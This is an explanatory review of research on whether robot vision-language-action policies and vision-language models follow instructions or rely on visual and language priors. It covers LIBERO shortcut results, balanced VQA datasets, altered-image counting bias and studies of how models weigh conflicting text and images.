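# Do multimodal agents follow user instructions or fall back on visual habits?

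## How an image and an instruction become an action

Many robots in research laboratories now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. The instruction should determine what the robot does, but it often did not in a small experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put a tissue bag, a snack bag and a plate in front of a robot arm and recorded 20 demonstrations of placing each bag on the plate. Both bags were on the table every time, but a camera on the left filmed all the tissue-bag demonstrations and a camera on the right filmed all the snack-bag ones. The researchers trained an established VLA called π0 on these 40 recordings, then gave it the view from one side and asked for the bag that had been fetched in the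 recordings from the other. The arm tended to go for the bag that matched the camera view instead of the one requested.

When the view and instruction were swapped in this way, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials. Human judges scored each trial from 0 (the robot tried to follow the instruction) to 1 (it plainly repeated the task it had learned for that view), and the average was 0.6. Clumsiness cannot explain this average, because the judges gave a 0 to any attempt to follow the instruction, even a failed one. The problem came from the recorded demonstrations, in which the camera angle always predicted the bag, so the network could reproduce every demonstration without using the instruction.

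In robotics, a *policy* maps what a robot senses to what it does. A policy takes a *scene shortcut* (some papers write "vision shortcut") when it does the task it learned for a scene regardless of the instruction. The shortcut comes from the policy's *visual prior*, which is what it would do given only the image.

### From tokens to movements

Most VLAs are built around a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a photograph. The VLM first turns both inputs into tokens, which are lists of numbers. A sentence yields roughly one token per word or piece of a word. An image encoder divides the picture into small squares and computes tokens from them. The network then processes the picture and sentence tokens together as one sequence.

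The tokens exchange information through *attention*. For each token, the network computes a weight for every other token it may draw on. The weights add up to one, and the token takes in a blend of the others in those proportions. This repeats in each layer. If all goes well, the words "snack bag" steer weight towards the squares of the image that show the snack bag. Connecting words to the right object or place in the current image is called *grounding*. No share of the weight is reserved for the instruction, and Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Vision Overrides Language* that a typical VLA receives a few dozen language tokens and hundreds or thousands of visual ones. They see a risk that the visual tokens will outweigh the instruction. This is a fair concern, but the weights are learned, so a single language token can in principle receive more weight than a thousand visual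 tokens combined.

A software agent that works from screenshots can stop at this stage, because it can write its next click as text. A robot needs numbers for its motors. Early VLAs such as Google's RT-2 also wrote those numbers as tokens, according to *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots. Many newer ones add an *action expert*, a smaller network that attends to the tokens inside the VLM and turns them into motion. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction, and outputs an *action chunk*, a short run of consecutive commands. The robot often carries out only the first part of the chunk, then takes new images and computes another chunk.

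Most action experts produce the chunk by flow matching or a related method, diffusion. In flow matching, the network trains on demonstrated chunks mixed with random noise and learns which way to push each mixture to bring it closer to the real chunk. At run time, it starts from pure noise and applies these pushes over a few steps to produce an executable movement. The method suits robots because there are usually several good ways to reach for a cup, and the average of two good ways may be a bad one. Because the starting noise is random, the same image and instruction can lead to different movements on different runs.

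The policy receives the instruction again with every chunk. The basic design has no separate module that fixes the task at the start, so the network has to infer the task each time from the instruction and the latest images. Those images soon show the arm partway through a movement. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that the chunks for different instructions differ most at the start of a task, as one would expect if the network infers the task partly from the movement already under way.

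### Learning from demonstrations

VLAs learn mainly by *imitation learning*. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the commands, and someone attaches a sentence such as "clean up the kitchen". Training then adjusts the network so that it gives the recorded movement a high probability. In the notation of Ai and colleagues, slightly simplified, it maximises the average over the recordings of

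log π(a | o, ℓ)

where a is the demonstrated chunk, o the recent observations, ℓ the instruction and π the probability that the policy assigns. (Flow matching optimises an approximation of this.) The formula includes the instruction, but it rewards only a match with the demonstrator's movement. A network that gets the match from the picture alone scores as well as one that used the words.

The VLM has already learned from images and text, much of it from the web. Pretraining on robot data follows, often on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million recorded episodes from many laboratories. The last stage is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a much smaller set of recordings from the user's own robot and tasks. This stage is hard to skip. Ai and colleagues concede that earlier VLAs often struggled to carry out even the instructions they had trained on unless someone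 fine-tuned them for the task. Yet the fine-tuning set can be very small compared with its effect. In the case of the two bags, a model with large-scale pretraining took its habits at that table from 40 recordings.

### The models

A handful of systems turn up again and again in this research. Their sizes count parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

OpenVLA-OFT is a refined version of the open-source model OpenVLA. It has seven billion parameters and was pretrained on Open X-Embodiment. It predicts the whole action chunk directly instead of using flow matching, so the same input always gives the same movement. Training penalises the difference between each predicted number and the demonstrated one.

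The π series comes from the company Physical Intelligence. π0 has about three billion parameters, most of them in a VLM called PaliGemma, with an action expert of 300 million that produces chunks of up to 50 steps. π0.5 improves on it by mixing robot recordings with other kinds of data in pretraining. π0.7, from 2026, has about five billion parameters, 860 million of them in the action expert. Its predecessors received only a short description of the task, but π0.7 can also take an instruction for the next step, a generated picture of how the scene should soon look, and notes on the desired speed and quality. During training the developers dropped these extras at random, so that the model would also work with only some of them.

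GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA, 2026) is an open, three-billion-parameter model for humanoid robots, released in April 2026. Its VLM is NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2*, which builds on the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL. A 32-layer diffusion network turns the VLM's output and the robot's current state into motor commands. The pretraining data included 20,854 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands, on the theory that robots can learn much about handling objects from human hands. Users then fine-tune the model for their own robot.

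*World-action models*, a separate class, learn to predict future video as well as movements, in the hope that predicting what happens to objects will help them handle those objects better. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them alongside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. LingBot-VA predicts future frames and actions together. Fast-WAM learns from video during training but skips video prediction at run time and outputs actions directly. Predicting video does not obviously help a model follow instructions, since it can predict in detail how it will move the wrong object.

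### LIBERO and its four suites

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm with one gripper works at a table or in a kitchen. Two cameras film the arm, one from outside and one at the wrist. Each command to the arm is a set of seven numbers that control how the hand moves and turns and whether the gripper opens or closes. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) includes 50 demonstrations of every task. Researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each.

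| Suite | What the tasks ask for | Does the scene identify the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Put a bowl on a plate; there are two identical bowls, and the instruction says where the right one stands | Usually: the layout changes with the task |
| Object | Put one named item in a basket | Usually: each assortment of items goes with one target |
| Long | Carry out a longer job with several steps | Usually |
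| Goal | Open a drawer, put the bowl on the plate, turn on the stove and so on | No: all ten tasks share one kitchen and the same objects |

The most important information about LIBERO is in the right-hand column. Hou and Zhao (2026) observe in *LangGap* that the benchmark typically gives each tabletop layout a single task, so the same view always goes with the same action. One Object scene, for instance, contains ketchup, barbecue sauce, salad dressing, alphabet soup, cream cheese and milk, and every demonstration in it moves the same item. Goal is an exception, because the view doesn't indicate the task and only the instruction distinguishes "turn on the stove" from nine other things the robot could do.

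Fang and colleagues removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98.2% of trials in Object, almost exactly its score with the instruction. In Goal it fell from 97.9% to 10.0%, about what a robot would score by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time. The same network, trained on all four suites together, produced both results. The imbalance between image tokens and word tokens hardly changes from suite to suite, so it cannot by itself explain why the model needed the instruction in Goal but hardly needed it in Object. A better explanation is that the demonstrations in Goal required the model to use the instruction, while those in Object did not.

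LIBERO was designed to study how a robot that learns tasks one after another carries knowledge from old tasks to new ones. For that purpose, it makes sense to vary the objects, the layout and the goal separately. In its early results, the small networks of 2023 did no better with an encoding of the full task description than with an encoding of a bare task number, so the description could work simply as a label for the task.

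### What "follows instructions" can mean

Current VLAs score above 90% on LIBERO, and it is tempting to conclude that they follow instructions. The phrase runs together three questions:

1. Do the words change the robot's behaviour at all?
2. Do they select the right task?
3. Do they decide whether the robot acts?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. If replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowers the success rate, the words evidently have some influence, but a sensible request may still fail to redirect the robot. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, random sentences lowered success in all four policies, but when the sentence named a different object in the same Object scene, the arm mostly went for the usual one. The robot with the two bags has the same weakness. To find out whether words select the task, a researcher has to keep the scene the same,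 ask for something else the robot could do there, and watch which task it carries out.

Whether the instruction determines if a robot acts at all is a separate question from whether it determines which task the robot does. It is easy to overlook because the standard success rate doesn't measure it. Jang and colleagues note that a robot that fails to complete the requested task may have stood still, tried and fumbled, or done a different task. The difference matters to a person with a hand on the table. In their tests, two versions of GR00T N1.7 completed whichever of the ten Goal tasks the instruction named in more than 90% of trials, but they also started moving in every trial where the instruction was blank.

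This is unsurprising given how the policy is trained. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the robot has finished the task, and some teams also delete the moments when the arm is still, so the training data contains no examples of waiting. In use, though, a robot will often need to wait, such as when speech recognition drops a command, the microphone picks up a nearby conversation, or someone asks for an object that is not there. Unless its builders add something to stop it, the policy still responds to each of these with a chunk of movement.

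## Balanced datasets for models that answered without looking

A robot that repeats the task it learned for a scene is following what it sees instead of the instruction. About ten years ago, researchers found the opposite problem in models that answer questions about photographs. Their answers depended largely on the wording of the question and hardly at all on the photograph. These models relied on a *language prior*, the answer a model would give from the question alone. Researchers responded by collecting pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers, which removed only some of the bias. Robot researchers now adapt this method by pairing one scene with two different instructions.

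### A test that a blind model could half pass

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) turned visual question answering into a standard test. The team took 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes and paid people online to write three questions about each. The writers had to stump an imaginary "smart robot" with questions that nobody could answer without the image. Ten other people then answered each question, and a model's answer earned full marks if at least three of the ten had given it.

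The instructions to the writers did not have the intended effect. A network trained on the questions alone scored 50.4%, and adding the images raised the score only to 57.8%. On "how many" questions, adding the images lowered accuracy slightly, from 43.8% to 40.3%.

People who had to guess without the photograph scored 40.8%, about ten points less than the blind network. They had only common sense, whereas the network had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions and answers from the same source. It had learned which questions people tend to ask in this dataset and what the usual answers are.

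Some of these tendencies were very strong. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, report that a model can score 87% on questions that start with "Do you see a" by answering "yes" without reading the rest. "Tennis" is right for 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that start with "How many". This is partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, and they usually ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture only when they can see one.

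### One question, two photographs

An obvious remedy would be to even out the answers, with as many "no" as "yes" in the whole dataset. Goyal and colleagues explain why this would fail. Questions that start with "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time, while those that start with "Is the man standing" have the answer "no" 69% of the time. Opposite leanings like these can cancel out in the total, and a blind model can still exploit each of them. In symbols, an even P(A), the distribution of answers overall, is not enough. P(A | Q), the distribution of answers to a given question, has to be even as well. So the researchers balanced the dataset one question at a time:

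1. They took a photograph from the original dataset with its question and its most common answer.
2. An image-recognition network turned every photograph into a list of numbers, and software found the 24 photographs whose lists were closest to the first one's.
3. A worker looked at these 24 and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if there is a woman in the picture.
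4. Ten new workers answered the question for the chosen photograph, and their most common answer became the correct one.

The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million combinations of question and photograph, nearly twice as many as the original.

In the original data, a blind model that always answers "no" to questions like "Is the man standing?" is right 69% of the time. Pairing a photograph of a seated man with one of a standing man removes this advantage, because the blind model receives the same input both times. If it always answers "no", it is right about the seated man and wrong about the standing man, so it scores 50% and never gets both right. If it instead answers "yes" with probability p each time, it is right about the standing man with probability p and about the seated man with probability 1 − p. Its average score is still 50%, and it gets both right with probability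 p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. A model that reliably does better than this must be using the image. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) makes the same point about an earlier set of clip-art scenes with yes/no questions, where giving the most common answer works about half the time on single scenes and never on both scenes of a pair.

Scores fell when Goyal and colleagues moved models from the old test to the balanced one. A blind network fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition fell from 60.4% to 54.2% overall, and from 81.2% to 70.4% on yes/no questions. Training the winner on VQA v2 raised its overall score to 59.1%, though some of the gain came from having more data. With a balanced training set of the original size, it reached 56.1%.

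The scores on whole pairs are worse. A person had picked the two photographs in each pair for having different answers, but one model of the time, trained on the original data, gave both the same answer in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. After balanced training, the model told more of the photographs apart, but it still gave the same answer in 49.4% of pairs and got both right in 17.7%.

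VQA v2 is also less balanced than intended. A blind network trained on it still scored 67.0% on the yes/no questions in its test set, well above the 50% in the worked example. Workers found no suitable partner among the 24 photographs for 22% of the original questions, so those questions stayed unpaired. In about 9% of cases, the ten new answers agreed with the old one. The lenient marking probably raises the blind network's score too, since "yes" and "no" can both earn full marks when people disagree.

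Some kinds of question were more likely than others to be left without a partner. Some concerned objects too small to affect the search for similar pictures. Others, such as "What color is the banana?", needed a photograph of a banana that isn't yellow. Balancing with real photographs therefore works well against regularities in how people ask questions, such as the 87% for "Do you see a", but much less well against regularities in the world, such as bananas being yellow.

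### Moving the answers, swapping the questions

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced VQA-CP ("changing priors"), a dataset that needs no new photographs. It rearranges the questions of both VQA versions so that each type of question has different common answers in training and in the test. If "tennis" dominates the answers to "What sport" questions in training, other sports dominate them in the test. This makes the language prior misleading, not just useless as it is with complementary pairs, so a model that depends on it can do worse than one that guesses.

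All the existing models in the study did much worse on VQA-CP than on the ordinary test, and one model fell behind another that it had previously beaten. So the old rankings had partly measured how well each model absorbed the statistics of the training set. A bad score on VQA-CP is good evidence that a model relies on those statistics, but a good score is harder to interpret, because a designer who knows how the test works can build a model that does well without using the picture, by avoiding whatever answer was common in training.

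*NaturalBench* (2024) returned to pairs and varied the question as well as the image. Suppose one photograph shows a dog on a sofa and another shows a dog on the floor:

| | Dog on the sofa | Dog on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dog on the sofa? | Yes | No |
| Is the dog on the floor? | No | Yes |

A model that ignores the photographs answers each question the same way for both photographs, while one that ignores the questions gives the same answer to both questions about a photograph. Either model gets two of the four answers right and can never get all four, whereas tossing a coin for each answer gets all four right once in sixteen attempts on average. The second question exposes a visual prior, and VQA v2 had no equivalent because it changed only the picture.

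The benchmark has 10,000 samples that people have checked. People score above 90% on it. GPT-4o and other models of 2024 lagged 50% to 70% behind people, and often chose the same answer whichever image they received. These models had learned from far more pictures and text than the small networks of 2016, but they still failed in the same way.

### Agents with one input missing

The blind network in the first VQA study is a *single-modality baseline*, a model that gets only one of the inputs the task supposedly requires. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) tested such baselines on tasks where agents move through simulated buildings to follow written directions or answer questions. Agents that had only the images, or only the words, rivalled some of the agents that had both.

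A corridor offers few ways to go, so an agent with a camera but no directions can often continue sensibly. Directions such as "turn left and go up the stairs" describe a sequence of moves that an agent without a camera can partly carry out. Researchers often compare a new agent with one that acts at random, but beating a random agent shows only that some input was useful. To show that an agent combines words and images, researchers need it to beat the best agent that has only one of the two.

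Robot benchmarks can fail this check badly. Fang and colleagues ran trials without an instruction, which were in effect an image-only baseline. The models scored almost perfectly in LIBERO's Object suite this way, so a model can hardly show there that it follows instructions.

### Objects with the wrong number of parts

VQA v2 used existing photographs, so it could not include one of a five-legged dog. Image generators can now make such a picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used them to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals and to alter the logos of car and shoe brands. They also used ordinary software to change flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and grids of repeating patterns. They asked neutral questions about the images, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

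The five leading models tested in 2025 answered every question about the normal pictures correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17.1%, and 75.7% of their answers would have been correct for the normal version. On the altered animals they averaged 2.1%. The overall average may overstate their performance, because it includes yes/no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing. People under time pressure scored between about 45% and 96%, so parts of the test are hard for humans too.

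Newer models score much higher on this test. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.3% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on a mix of the test's counting and yes/no questions. The best of the five earlier models, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 20.3% on the counting questions and 29.6% on the yes/no ones.

The bias is still easy to find. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of a normal and an altered image, mostly with small numbers so that counting itself would be easy. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Humans got 97.5% of the altered images right, but this score uses the majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes. In 77% of their mistakes, the models gave the normal number. Had they simply miscounted, the mistakes would have spread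 over other numbers as well. The models gave the normal number in about two thirds of cases when parts had been removed, compared with 22% to 36% when parts had been added.

A good score on normal images is weak evidence that a model will do well on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, behind some smaller open models.

Results also vary with the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of the original pictures but only 15.1% of the altered ones. For the altered pictures, 84.5% of its answers matched what prior knowledge would suggest. But it correctly answered 85.1% of the questions about altered industrial images.

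The lowest recent scores come from a new test by Lan and colleagues, on which six models averaged between 17.8% and 31.3%. Its pictures include chairs with five legs, furry mugs, and toasters in place of laboratory microscopes. These scores need some caution because the researchers discarded every item that Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly and made the models answer in a few words without reasoning first. For two of the four kinds of item, a model also had to get four related questions right to earn any credit. The test shows that it is still possible to make pictures that current models get wrong, but it provides little evidence of how often they fail on unselected pictures. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) has a similar problem. Commercial models scored 27% to 38% on its most image-dependent questions, but those questions were rated 4.1 out of 5 for difficulty, compared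 with 2.5 for the questions they were developed from. Some of the errors may therefore have nothing to do with guessing. Pairing each unusual picture with a normal one helps because a correct answer on the normal picture shows that the model can handle the question.

The models' failure on the altered pictures differs from the one in 2015, because these models do process the image, at least enough to recognise a dog. Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read the number of legs from the output of image encoders with 95.3% accuracy, so the information had reached the model in usable form. Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing names such as "parrot" with "animal" in the questions made almost no difference, so the object's appearance, rather than its name, seems to trigger the error.

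Weakening the visual trigger helps somewhat. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some images contain digital alterations produced the same gain, and letting four of the models reason before answering produced a gain of 3.8 points. Vo and colleagues gained 21 points by removing backgrounds, but for some of the flags and boards this meant redrawing the picture into something quite unlike the original. They also found that as reasoning got longer, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% and then declined.

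"Answering without looking" describes the early models better than it describes these, which recognise something familiar and give the answer that normally goes with it. A robot does something similar when it recognises a table and carries out the usual task there.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail easy visual questions on a single attempt, so *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests how consistently they succeed. It has 136 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. Each task has three close variants with changed names, word order or picture details, making a family of four prompts. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times.

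The usual score is the share of individual answers that are correct. The strict score is the chance that sixteen answers, four to each of the four prompts in a family, are all correct. If a model answers a prompt correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The strict score is the product of these chances for the four prompts. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family, its usual score is 23/24, or 96%, and its strict score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%.

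The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% by the usual measure and 92.4% by the strict one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 93.4% to 73.7%. When one of the top twelve models made a mistake in a family of four prompts, it usually got only one wrong, and models from different companies often failed on the same one. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt but had little trouble with the other three, so a test with only those three would have missed the weakness.

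Old habits account for only a small part of these failures. A language model classified 73% of the wrong answers as misperception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting. In another 8%, the tested model answered the familiar version of a question and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. These categories can overlap, because a miscount that gives the usual number could belong to either. But most of the pictures don't conflict with a familiar answer, and for those the main problem seems to be misperception. More reasoning does little to correct it. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

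The researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model got wrong, so these failure rates are higher than a user would see with ordinary easy questions. The gap between the two scores still matters for an agent that has to read the same screen or shelf hundreds of times a day.

### What balanced training carries over

If a model's answers follow what is usual, training it on unusual pictures should help. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) tested this by training two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Before training, both models scored 0% on Vo and colleagues' altered animals. Afterwards they scored between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and the training method. The models could already count before training, since they were close to perfect on a version of the animal questions without the bias.

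On the logos, flags and other subjects, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Learning that the number of legs can vary taught the models little about the stripes on a shoe. Balanced data seems to break only the links that its examples contradict. Datasets of real photographs leave many of the strongest links intact, because exceptions to them are so rare that pictures of them are hard to find.

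## What vision-language models believe when text and image disagree

A picture of a five-legged dog conflicts with what a model learned in training, but an image can also conflict with the text in the prompt. When a photograph shows a blue sky and the sentence beside it describes the sky as grey, many VLMs give answers that go with the text. We would expect the opposite if robots ignored instructions because the VLMs inside them gave too little weight to text.

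### Blind faith in text, and in images

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected questions about photographs, scanned documents and mathematical figures. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one description that supports the right answer and another that supports a wrong one. Ten VLMs then answered the questions from prompts containing the image, one of the descriptions and a warning that the text might contain errors.

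To find out which source a model followed, the researchers also asked each question with only the picture and with only the text. They kept the cases where these two answers differed. The *text preference ratio* is the share of these cases in which the model, given both sources, repeated its text-only answer and not its picture-only answer. It leaves out answers that matched neither. These are some of the results for everyday photographs with a false description:

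| Model | Accuracy without a description | Accuracy with a false one | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |

The researchers call this "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA-NeXT but hardly fits Claude Sonnet, which lost no accuracy. They also tested whether models could identify the brand behind a web page from a screenshot and the page's code, which phishing sites can fill with misleading names. False names in the code cut the accuracy of the open model Molmo-7B from 87.4% to 41.4% but did not affect GPT-4o's.

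Deng and colleagues suggest that VLMs are biased toward text because they learn from far more pure text than text with images. But most VLMs are trained this way, so the explanation would predict much the same bias in all of them.

In this test the picture was always right, so a model that ignored the text would still have looked sensible. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) gave models conflicting pairs, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked them to report either what the picture shows or what the caption says. Two of the four models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, lost far more accuracy when asked to report the caption than when asked to report the picture. When models in the experiment made errors, they mostly named the object from the other source. Reading out a caption takes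 almost no skill, so these two models were ignoring the text in favour of the image.

Another of the four, Qwen2.5-VL, favored the picture or the caption depending on the dataset. With ordinary photographs from Pascal VOC, it reported the picture correctly 91.7% of the time and the caption 86.0%. With CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, it reported the picture correctly 34.5% of the time and the caption 98.3%. The small size of the CIFAR-10 pictures probably explains much of the difference.

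The models had encoded both sources, since simple classifiers could read the pictured object and the captioned object from the later layers and tell whether the two matched. Hua and colleagues then looked for parts of Qwen2.5-VL that affect which object the model gives as its answer. Each attention layer contains many *heads*, which compute separate sets of attention weights, and the researchers multiplied the output of one head at a time. Amplifying one head tenfold, which they call a *router head*, favoured whichever source the prompt asked for. It raised accuracy by 9.9 points on CIFAR-10 pictures and 6.3 points on Pascal VOC captions, but lowered it by 4.9 points on captions about the colours of birds. Other heads promote one source regardless of the request. Amplifying one that promotes images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures by 12.9 points and lowered it on Pascal VOC captions by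 31.0.

More recent models don't have a fixed preference either. Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounding on Request* that Qwen3.5-4B followed the text in 84% of conflicts about which things appear in a photograph, but followed the image in 70% of conflicts about simple properties such as colour, shape and number.

### A rule for combining the two

Psychologists once had a similar dispute about whether sight dominates the other senses. Experiments with blurred vision showed that it depends on how reliable each sense is at the time. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) applies this idea to VLMs, using 2,765 questions that each come with a picture and a passage supporting different answers. Each picture has six versions, from sharp to heavily blurred, and each passage has six, from intact to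 one with every word replaced at random, giving 36 combinations per question.

For each version, the researchers computed how strongly a model preferred the text's answer:

s = log [ P(text's answer) / P(picture's answer) ]

A positive s means that the model favours the text, and a negative s that it favours the picture. Blurring the picture raised s and garbling the passage lowered it, as one would expect. The researchers then predicted s with this rule:

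s = βT·eT + βV·eV + prior

The prior is the value of s when the model gets only the question. The evidence from the text, eT, is the value of s when the model gets the question and the passage but no picture, minus the prior. The evidence from the picture, eV, is calculated in the same way, with the picture in place of the passage. It is usually negative because the picture supports the other answer. The weights βT and βV describe how much each source counts when both are present. Each model has one pair of weights per dataset, while the evidence varies from question to question.

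The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. The log-odds after seeing some evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the log of a ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one answer divided by its probability under the other. If the text and the picture are independent once the answer is fixed, their ratios multiply, so the logs add up. An ideal observer would set both weights to 1. Other values allow for a bias towards one source.

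Suppose that eT = 4, eV = −2, βT = 0.6, βV = 1 and the prior is 0. Then

s = 0.6 × 4 + 1 × (−2) + 0 = 0.4

and the probability of the text's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%. The model follows the text even though it gives the image more weight, because the text is much stronger evidence. If a few garbled words reduce eT to 3, s becomes −0.2 and the model switches to the picture, with the same weights as before. Small changes in quality can therefore produce sudden switches when the two sources are nearly in balance. This may be what happened in *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), where degrading an image lowered a model's image-only accuracy gradually but caused a sharp switch to the text when the two conflicted.

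Barua and colleagues compared their rule with several others on four open models. They fitted the weights to versions in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted s for new questions in which both sources were degraded. R² is the share of the variation in s that a rule accounts for.

| Rule | Chance of the text's answer in the example | R² for the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the source that is more decisive on its own | 98% | 0.45–0.61 |
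| Add the evidence, with both weights fixed at 1 | 88% | 0.48–0.72 |
| Add the evidence, with fitted weights | 60% | 0.69–0.86 |
| The same, plus a term for interaction between the sources | Depends on the extra term | 0.69–0.86 |
| Fitted weights, plus a free weight for the prior and a constant | Depends on the extra terms | 0.69–0.87 |

The poor result in the first row matters because a model that picked the clearer source each time could also produce smooth averages over many questions. The last two rows show that extra flexibility gains almost nothing. When the researchers damaged the inputs in other ways, by blacking out pixels and making the passages vaguer, the old weights predicted s about as well as newly fitted ones.

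With undamaged inputs, the text was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the picture for every model and dataset. This is partly due to the design, because the passage states its answer, while the model has to work out the picture's. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave the text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of the picture. Gemma3-4B weighted the two about equally or modestly favoured text, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text up to 1.45 times the weight. The real averages can be similar to the example. For Qwen3.5-4B on everyday photographs, the text contributed about 0.43 × 6.1 = 2.6 and the picture about 0.76 × (−3.0) = −2.3.

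A high text preference ratio could therefore mean that a model overweights text or that the text was easier to use. Barua and colleagues didn't test LLaVA-NeXT, so its 85.5% ratio could be due to either or both.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, had already found that models become steadily less likely to follow the text or the image as that source becomes more uncertain relative to the other. They defined a model's inherent preference as the difference in uncertainty at which it follows each source equally often. But the two methods give different results for Qwen2.5-VL. Zhang and colleagues found a clear inherent preference for images, whereas Barua and colleagues found nearly equal weights in the seven-billion-parameter version and a preference for text in the smaller one.

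*Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) reports a result that is harder to fit into the rule. When a picture of one arithmetic problem accompanied the text of another, five of six open models reacted more strongly to damage to the text. When a chart accompanied a report that contradicted it, all six reacted more strongly to damage to the chart, as did GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. This reversal remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy. The rule can accommodate the reversal if the weights differ between tasks, but it doesn't predict the weights, so anyone using it has to measure them for each model and type of task.

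The rule also predicts probabilities for two prepared answers, which is not quite the same as predicting what a model will write. When Barua and colleagues let the models reason and then choose between the two answers, 75% to 82% of the consistent choices matched the sign of s.

### Losing the right answer in the late layers

The rule describes the outcome but not how the network arrives at it. In *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined this process by applying a model's final output step to its internal state after each layer, as if the network stopped there. They built 5,969 questions with both truthful and false accompanying text. For this analysis, they used only the questions that a model always answered correctly with truthful text.

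When LLaVA-1.6 gave the false text's answer, the picture's answer had usually been more probable in the early and middle layers and lost its lead late in the network. The researchers call this *late-layer textual override*. The most abrupt change in each case went towards the text in 85% of failures and towards the picture in 89% of the conflicts that the model resolved correctly. These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because a failure is by definition a case that ends with the text's answer, so late changes in failures will tend to go towards the text.

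Li and colleagues provide better evidence with a repair that mixes the earlier answer back into the output. The answer's weight is c(1 − r), where c is its probability at the abrupt change and r is the fraction of that probability that remains at the end. An answer with c = 0.8 and r = 0.25 gets a weight of 0.6, while an answer that keeps all its probability gets a weight of zero. With the repair, LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on questions with false text rose from 42.4% to 49.5%. For Qwen3-VL, a newer model that is much less affected by false text, it rose from 75.6% to 77.4%. So the override accounts for some of the errors, but most remain after the repair.

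Models don't always favour the picture's answer at first. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a picture and stored knowledge, such as a picture of a blue banana. In the ten models they tested, the picture's answer (blue) typically overtook the usual one (yellow) between 36% and 71% of the way through the network. The internal trace of the unusual colour was about equally strong whether or not the model answered correctly. Both studies suggest that these errors often arise after the model has taken in the relevant part of the image.

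### Requests with a false count

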